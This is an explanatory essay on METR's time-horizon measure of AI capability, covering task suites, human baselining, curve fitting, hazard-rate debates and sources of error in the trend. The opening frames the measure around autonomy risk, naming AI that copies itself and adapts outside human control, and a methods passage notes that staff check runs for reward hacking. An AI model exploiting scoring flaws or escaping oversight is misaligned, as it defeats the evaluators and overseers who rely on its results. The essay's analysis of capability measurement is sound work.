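# Is human completion time a sound unit for AI autonomy risk?

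## What does it mean to measure an AI in human hours?

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability in units of human working time. An AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours has roughly an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published time horizons for many leading models. These have risen from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to about a working week for the strongest models in METR's November 2026 update.

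Part of the interest in the measure comes from concern about autonomy risk, the risk of serious harm from AI systems that carry out long chains of action without human direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out METR's method, gives the examples of an AI that develops chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on its own and an AI that copies itself and adapts outside human control. Many AI developers have promised to choose their safeguards according to how capable their models are, so they need measures that keep working as the models improve. Most benchmarks stop being useful fairly soon because models reach the top scores faster each year, and a score of 80% on one test can't be compared directly with a score of 40% on another. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale that could cover both GPT-2 and Claude 3.7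 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2025, in a unit that people outside the field already understood.

The idea is older than METR's paper. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating AI systems by how long humans need for the tasks the systems can do. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo and point to similar concepts in the work of Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who both write about the risks of advanced AI. METR turned the proposal into a measurement. In its announcement of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also gave a reason for choosing length. AI agents (models connected to tools so they can act over many steps) seemed to have most of the skills that single steps required, but to fail at stringing long sequences of steps together.

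### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures a time horizon on a fixed collection of tasks called a task suite. The original suite ranged from trivial questions to substantial projects. One three-second task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to infer from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. METR scores every task automatically.

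METR then needs each task's human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the task while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one baseliner takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The calculation excludes failed attempts. On tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts in the original study succeeded. For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no human timing and used researchers' estimates. Who the baseliners are also matters. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that an error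 as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Next, the AI attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to its web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold that represents human performance. Staff also check the runs for reward hacking, in which an AI earns the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

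The last step is to fit a success curve, the line that gives an AI's chance of success at each human time. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time, the curve is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂(*t*)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is likelier. A straight line is a sensible fit because log-odds, unlike probabilities, aren't confined between zero and one. On the right side, log₂(*t*) goes up by one each time the human time doubles, so β is how much the AI's log-odds fall with each doubling, and α sets the overall height of the line. METR fits α and β separately for each AI. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate the result.

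The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The log-odds are zero there, so log₂(*t*) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β). Kwa and colleagues write the curve with the horizon as a fitted parameter, which is equivalent.

An AI with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 has an α of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, with *t* in hours. A one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are +1.2, the odds are about 3.3 to 1, and the chance is 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so the task has to be 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings shorter than four hours, which is about 48 minutes.

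The fivefold drop from four hours to 48 minutes is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio depends only on β. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be 2.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Extending the same line to 99% reliability gives a horizon of a little over one minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate.

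METR borrowed the form of the curve from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Exam statisticians infer a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people and never revises it based on how AI systems perform. A time horizon is therefore informative only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems.

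### What is in the suites

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, METR's earlier collection of software tasks, supplied 97, with human times from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 were new "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer, and the chart could not have reached back to 2019 without such short tasks.

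In January 2026 METR moved to a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly where a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. Baseliners had timed only five of those 31, and the rest had estimated times.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeeded at almost every task in it. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

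The November 2026 update responds to this problem. METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Some of the additions call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Times for short tasks come from people who did them, but times for long tasks are usually experts' guesses. This is a real weakness, because the unit's appeal is that it rests on timed human work.

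### The trend and the latest readings

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. They estimated that the best measured horizon had a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon estimate. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for AI systems given their length, every model's horizon will be overestimated, but the slope will hardly change.

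Newer models improved faster than the long-run trend. On the January 2026 suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of this faster rate came from the choice of tasks. With the original suite, the figure for models since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models (one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%) and raised those for recent ones (GPT-5 rose by 55%), which made the trend steeper. Press reports, such as Newsroom America's, sometimes give four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart. The original paper's figure was seven months, and four is close to the rate for recent models.

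Readings on the January 2026 suite show both the climb and the growing uncertainty:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

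The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. The interval runs from most of a working day to more than a working week and a half.

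METR's latest account of the trend is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites the news outlet The Information. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. When doubling times are this short, a small error in the estimate greatly changes the projected growth. A doubling time of five months would mean growth of about fivefold a year, and two months would mean 64-fold. Faisal also reports, again citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

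### What the number does not mean

METR estimated a time horizon of just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original task suite, an example also used in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The figure refers to how long tasks take a human, though many people think it means the model can work by itself for nearly five hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent might finish a five-hour task in one hour, or run all night and fail, and it would still count as a five-hour task because that is how long it takes a human.

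The people METR times start without knowing the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who has maintained the same code for years would often be much quicker.

METR uses "long task" to mean work that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or a thousand copies of an AI) could solve them in parallel.

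Nearly all of the tasks behind the published horizons come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can check. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do a day's work in every job. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

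An AI can often fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon, so it is a mistake to assume that they are all safe to delegate. In the worked example above, an AI with a four-hour horizon still fails almost one time in four on one-hour tasks. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it will complete a task of that length therefore depends largely on the particular task, and the time horizon can't be used to predict which tasks it will complete.

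Outside the test suite, the safe length may be much shorter still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had no METR readings for these models, so he inferred them from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Some of the gap could come from that conversion, but the conversion would have to be very bad to produce all of it.

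## Why would tasks that take people longer be harder for an AI?

Standard benchmarks rank questions by how few people can answer them, which mostly measures expertise. By 2025 AI models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that defeat nearly everyone, yet they still failed at everyday errands with several parts, so a lack of expertise can't have been what held them back. David Rein, a METR researcher, told AXRP that METR therefore tries to take expertise out of the measurement. It counts only skilled people's successes, so the times should mostly reflect the amount of work. Rein's intuition, which he called speculative, is that human time then tracks something like the number of actions a task needs. METR (2026) likewise describes a time horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning work that has to happen in order.

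Human time predicts AI success well on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the AI models they tested and compared it with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks. That is high for a measure that was not adjusted to fit AI results, though some of it comes from the wide range of task sizes. The first version of GPT-4 succeeded on 98% of the tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, 23% of the HCAST tasks and none of the eight-hour research problems. Almost any measure of size would separate those groups. Human time is a weaker guide among tasks of similar length, as GPT-5's mixed record on two-hour tasks showed, and researchers have found that AI success rates barely change with human time on tasks from ordinary jobs.

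Even a strong correlation between human completion time and AI failure doesn't explain why longer tasks would be harder for an AI. An AI doesn't get tired, and one that can do the first hour of a job could presumably do the second.

### A chain of steps

The usual answer is that a longer task has more steps at which the AI can fail. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all *n* right is *p*ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, an AI completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

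Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this argument to work out how many steps an AI can manage at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
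| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When the error rate per step is small, ln(*p*) is close to minus the error rate, so the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to explain why time horizons can grow exponentially while scores on short benchmarks flatten out. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it would double the length of task the AI can finish.

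The argument can't fully explain METR's trend. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a widely used scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that training compute doubles every six to ten months. At that pace, a 90-fold increase would take three to five and a half years, whereas horizons doubled every seven months. Most of the growth must therefore have come from better algorithms and training methods, or from improvements in something the formula leaves out.

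The derivation simplifies a lot by assuming that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the AI never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues knew this and tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave AI models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the AI received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer directly, without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment got the whole sequence right less than half the time by turn 15.

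Accuracy on each turn also fell as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the AI's earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the AI made at turn 100. Very large models had the same weakness, although they were almost perfect when the record contained no errors. In "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. So a constant error rate described the older kind of model poorly but may describe the newer kind better, at least on a task this simple.

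The assumption that agents never recover from mistakes is less realistic. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of late 2024, the figure was 2 of 32. Newer models notice mistakes and try something else. METR's tasks also allow recovery, because very few of them penalize a single error. An agent that breaks a program can usually fix it and carry on, so a "step" in the chain has to mean an obstacle the agent never gets past, not just any mistake.

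### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, took the chain of steps to its simplest form in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Radioactive atoms decay in this way. If *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon and *t* is the task's human time, the chance of success is:

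2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, measured in human working time. This explains why an AI that can do a day's work half the time can't do two days' work just as often. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 50% chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Dividing the task differently doesn't change this, because six ten-minute pieces carry the same total risk as one hour-long piece.

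The formula also gives the horizon at every other success rate. For 80%, 2^(−*t*/*h*) must equal 0.8, so *t* is *h* times log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*. An AI with a four-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. A lower hazard rate lengthens all of these horizons by the same factor, so the 50% and 80% horizons should double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found that they very nearly do, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days.

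Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well overall as METR's own, with one adjustable number per AI instead of two. But a constant hazard rate makes the 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues had already measured ratios of four to six. The measured curves were flatter than a constant hazard rate predicts, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

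People's success rate fell even more slowly as tasks got longer. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but also that the figure might come from combining results from people of different ability.

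### The revision

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure, or hazard rate, changes over time. The chance of success is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

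These differences are large away from the 50% horizon. The table compares three curves that share the same horizon:

| Task length | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

In February 2026, Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI. He also noted that κ had hardly changed as the models improved, and that almost all the progress was in λ. Newer models seemed to have become less likely to fail at every point in a task, but the way that risk changed during the task had not become any more like the pattern in people.

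However, Hamilton's Weibull curve fits no better overall than METR's curve. Each was the better fit for seven of the 14 AI models. The two curves are nearly the same for success rates between 20% and 80% but diverge widely outside that range. Ord calculated that the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is one twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. There is no good way to choose between the curves when an agent must be that reliable, and Ord called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

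### What a comparison across tasks can't show

Hamilton and Ord both took a κ below 1 to mean that an agent that gets through the early parts of a task becomes less likely to fail in the later ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the data can't support this, because each of METR's tasks has a single length and the success curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones.

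An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose half the tasks of every length are mild and half are harsh. The AI fails at a constant 8% per hour on mild tasks, which gives it a half-life of eight hours, and at a constant 50% per hour on harsh tasks, which gives it a half-life of one hour.

| Task length | Success on mild tasks | Success on harsh tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate per hour since the row above |
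|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 25% | almost 0% | 12.5% | 8% |

The last column falls from 29% to 8%, although the hazard rate is constant within each task. At one hour, the AI still completes many of the harsh tasks. By eight hours, nearly all its successes are on mild ones, so the average failure rate approaches the mild group's low rate. The mixture has a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours, almost four times its 80% horizon of about 37 minutes. That ratio is close to what Kwa and colleagues measured, and the mixture produces it without the AI improving during a task.

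Zhao proved that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant-rate tasks could have produced the curve exactly, and so could a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises. In Zhao's framework, the fitted κ is only a lower limit on the shape within a task, so a value of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, the Weibull fit returned a κ of 0.53. Ord had warned about this kind of mixing in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

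### What repeated runs can show

METR runs each AI on the same task several times, so its data can show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for that AI. Suppose an AI succeeds on half of its runs on tasks of a given length. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, two runs both succeed half the time. An analyst can therefore estimate how much the tasks differ from how often runs agree, and then allow for those differences.

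Zhao's test uses the fact that, with a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. This holds for each task, so it also holds for a mixture. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a two-hour task both succeed is 71% for mild tasks (84% squared) and 6% for harsh ones. The average is 38%, the same as for a single run at four hours. The matching length would be more than double if the hazard fell during tasks and less than double if it rose.

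In METR's data, two successes on a task tend to be about as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long. For GPT-5, the longer task was only 1.2 times as long. Zhao found no AI for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling hazard, and for the five strongest models measured on the original suite, it pointed to a rising one. The evidence for a rising hazard is shakier on the January 2026 suite, where the result held for nine of ten leading models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of the ten when he kept only tasks that baseliners had actually timed.

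The test does not establish that agents get worse as they go along, because it assumes that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. It also treats a long task as an extended short one, when it may be a different kind of problem. A "rising hazard" might only mean that difficulty for the AI grows faster than human time does. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, which would separate these explanations. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes closest so far, but it tested adding up numbers, which is very different from software engineering.

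None of this undermines the time horizon, which requires only that success falls as human time rises, whatever the mechanism. But the chain of steps becomes a much weaker explanation, because agreement between runs suggests that success depends heavily on which task the AI gets, and length is only one of the things that make a task hard.

### Time and difficulty in test theory

Specialists in exam statistics have long treated a question's difficulty and the time it takes as separate properties. In the response-time models of the psychometrician Wim van der Linden, each question has one number for how hard it is and another for how much time it takes. The two often correlate, but they don't have to. A riddle can be harder than adding up a long column of figures, even if it takes less time.

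Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a similar case to Rein. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how. The equation seems harder, but timing only the people who succeed hides the difference. Rein replied that METR wants to set that kind of difficulty aside. METR's task suite doesn't entirely exclude it, though. One of the long tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of an old hashing algorithm, which Rein said depends more on expertise than on taking many actions in a row.

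METR takes a task's difficulty directly from how long it takes people. This gives each AI's horizon in hours, and the horizon doesn't change when other AI systems are added to the comparison. The disadvantage is that the method can't treat a task as harder or easier than its length implies. Largely the same tasks are hard for different AI models, with an average correlation of 0.73 between the tasks that one model and another can complete. Tasks therefore have a difficulty that is shared across AI models, and human time only approximates it.

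Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how hard tasks are for AI separately from how long they take people. They inferred each task's AI difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and modelled it as a function of human time, plus a part shared by similar tasks and a remainder particular to each task. Human time predicted AI difficulty well overall, but the remainder gives "80% horizon" two possible meanings. It could be the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. Zhao cites an analysis in which accounting for this variation in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

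## Whose hours are counted, and how much do people differ?

Human completion time only approximates how hard a task is for an AI, and the time itself is uncertain. A four-hour rating comes from a handful of people working under particular rules, and another handful might have needed two hours or nine. Errors of that size make it hard to tell whether a model's horizon is five hours or ten. They have much less effect on estimates of how fast horizons are growing, unless they are larger on long tasks than on short ones.

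### Who the baseliners are

Kwa and colleagues report that METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, a practice Nathan Witkin criticizes in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI news outlet Transformer. For HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, about 140 engineers made 563 attempts, or roughly four each.

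Baseliners work in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens and audio, and staff review the recordings to prevent cheating.

METR paid HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. If a task took four hours on average, a baseliner on $75 an hour who succeeded in two hours would earn $300 ($150 in wages and a $150 bonus), or $600 if nobody was faster. One who succeeded in six hours would earn $600 ($450 in wages and the same $150 bonus), as much as the fastest person and twice as much as someone who took two hours but wasn't the fastest.

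Witkin argues that this encouraged people to take their time, which would be true for someone with nothing else to do. But someone with another task waiting is better off finishing quickly, because even without the speed bonus, the two-hour attempt pays $150 an hour and the six-hour attempt only $100. Kwa and colleagues thought the pay instead rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up on a hard task, so that they could move on to one where they expected to earn more.

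Other parts of the suite have different rules for human times. METR's own employees timed the single-step tasks in a special web app, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is far too much for a two-second task. The seven RE-Bench research problems have no measured completion time. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an AI succeeds if it matches the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. The RE-Bench participants could also use AI tools, which METR did not allow on the HCAST tasks.

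The original study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Each single-step task had three or four timings. The 286 successful attempts at longer tasks covered about 82 tasks, an average of about 3.5 each, though Witkin reasonably suspects that easy tasks had more than hard ones.

### From a few attempts to one number

Suppose six engineers try the same task. Four of them finish, in one, two, four and eight hours. The other two give up, one after four hours and one after eight. There are several defensible ways to say how long the task takes:

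| Rule | Human time |
|---|---|
| The fastest engineer | 1 hour |
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's rule) | 2.8 hours |
| Geometric mean of all six, as if the two who gave up had finished at that moment | 3.6 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 3.75 hours |
| Survival analysis of all six | about 4.5 hours |
| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 6.75 hours |

Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, treats a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task would take that person more than eight hours. The figure here is the median, assuming the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The last row gives the average number of hours an employer would have to pay for to get the task done once.

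METR prefers the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean because people's times differ by multiples. Someone who takes eight hours over a two-hour task is about as unusual as someone who takes half an hour, but the slow attempt raises an arithmetic mean far more than the fast one lowers it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted AI success better. The choice makes only a modest difference, since one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months after it came out, estimated that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher.

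Ignoring failures is harder to justify. Kwa and colleagues did so partly because they would have needed many more attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with the time people spend on it. They also thought that many failures had causes that don't apply to an AI. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others quit for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

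But some people must have failed because the task was hard, and leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. This bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. METR measured its baseliners' time horizon as an hour and a half, though one might expect about eight hours, since METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the measured figure artificially low because so many people gave up early, but they also say that their ratings of long tasks may be too short. METR's follow-up on other kinds of work, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), instead counts a task as longer if fewer people succeeded at it.

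### How far apart people are

The 25% gap between the two kinds of average gives a rough idea of how much people differ. If the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve, that gap means about two-thirds of people take between half and twice the typical time. The factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted on 29 November 2026, implies a slightly wider spread. With that spread, even the geometric mean of three successful attempts is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6.

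METR's published confidence intervals show how much a horizon would change with a different sample of tasks and runs, but they treat each task's human time as exactly known. Witkin objects to this, as does the analysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that the intervals for model horizons widened by only 14%. The effect is small because the errors partly cancel across a suite's many tasks. If the people who tried one task happened to be slow, the people who tried some other task were probably quick.

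Errors in the same direction on every task don't cancel. If METR's baseliners all took 2.3 times as long as the workers a reader has in mind, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the January 2026 suite would be 2.3 hours instead of 5.3. If the baseliners were faster by the same factor, it would be about 12 hours. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put the same model at roughly seven or eight hours. These changes are large compared with METR's (2026) correction in March, when fixing a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

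The right completion time for a task depends on whom the AI is compared with, so collecting more data from the same people can't settle it. The METR author accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. Kwa and colleagues point out that the baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, so completion times would be longer if ordinary engineers were the comparison.

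### Outsiders and maintainers

Skill is only part of what makes someone fast. Kwa and colleagues took some real jobs from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the time its maintainers needed with the time hired baseliners needed. They had both times for four jobs:

| Job | Maintainer | Baseliner | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that crashed | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 76 minutes |
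| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes |
| One half of a two-part repair | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 64 minutes |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

The maintainers had context that the baseliners lacked. They knew where everything was, what had gone wrong before and what their colleagues would accept as a good fix. The baseliners also had to look up some of the tools and techniques that the project used. General ability can't explain most of the gap, because the baseliners were experienced engineers and ordinary differences in talent don't make someone take 18 times as long to write some comments.

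Outside baseliners needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the job took a maintainer five minutes or 20, as if understanding the project took a fixed amount of time. This extra time varies much less than the often-quoted ratio that Kwa and colleagues use to summarise the gap, which ranges from 5 to 18 times. If the pattern held on a job that took a maintainer eight hours, a baseliner would be only 13% to 19% slower. Four jobs can't establish this, and one baseliner's work wasn't good enough to use without changes. The longest job took a maintainer nearly four hours and has no baseliner time for comparison. Still, these data give little reason to think that an eight-hour METR task would take an insider only an hour.

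The researchers also gave these jobs to three AI models from 2024, and the baseliners' times predicted the results better. None of the models managed the commenting job in 30 runs, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but isn't for one that takes an hour and a half. The models struggled for different reasons than the baseliners, though. They knew the tools well but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

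This is a good argument for timing outsiders to predict what an AI can do, but their times are a poor basis for estimating how much of an experienced employee's day the AI could take over. METR acknowledges that its times are probably longer than experts would need in their usual jobs, where they have much more context.

How long a task takes also depends on the person's tools. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, each with one of two Anthropic models randomly assigned as an assistant. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study covered a single task, but it illustrates a problem with using human hours as the unit. If METR timed people with the latest assistants, its tasks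 would get shorter every year, and an AI's horizon could fall without the AI getting worse. Banning assistants keeps the hours comparable over time, but those hours then describe a way of working that fewer and fewer engineers use.

### Errors that change the trend

METR's usual defence is that the growth of horizons matters more than their level. Whether errors in human times affect growth depends on how they vary with the length of the task. Suppose the longest measured horizon is one hour and then doubles every four months:

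| Months | Measured horizon | If every task really takes half as long | If the overestimate grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.6 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |

Halving every human time lowers the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. In the last column, METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for eight-hour tasks. Correcting them lowers the time horizons of later models more than those of earlier ones, so progress is slower than it looked.

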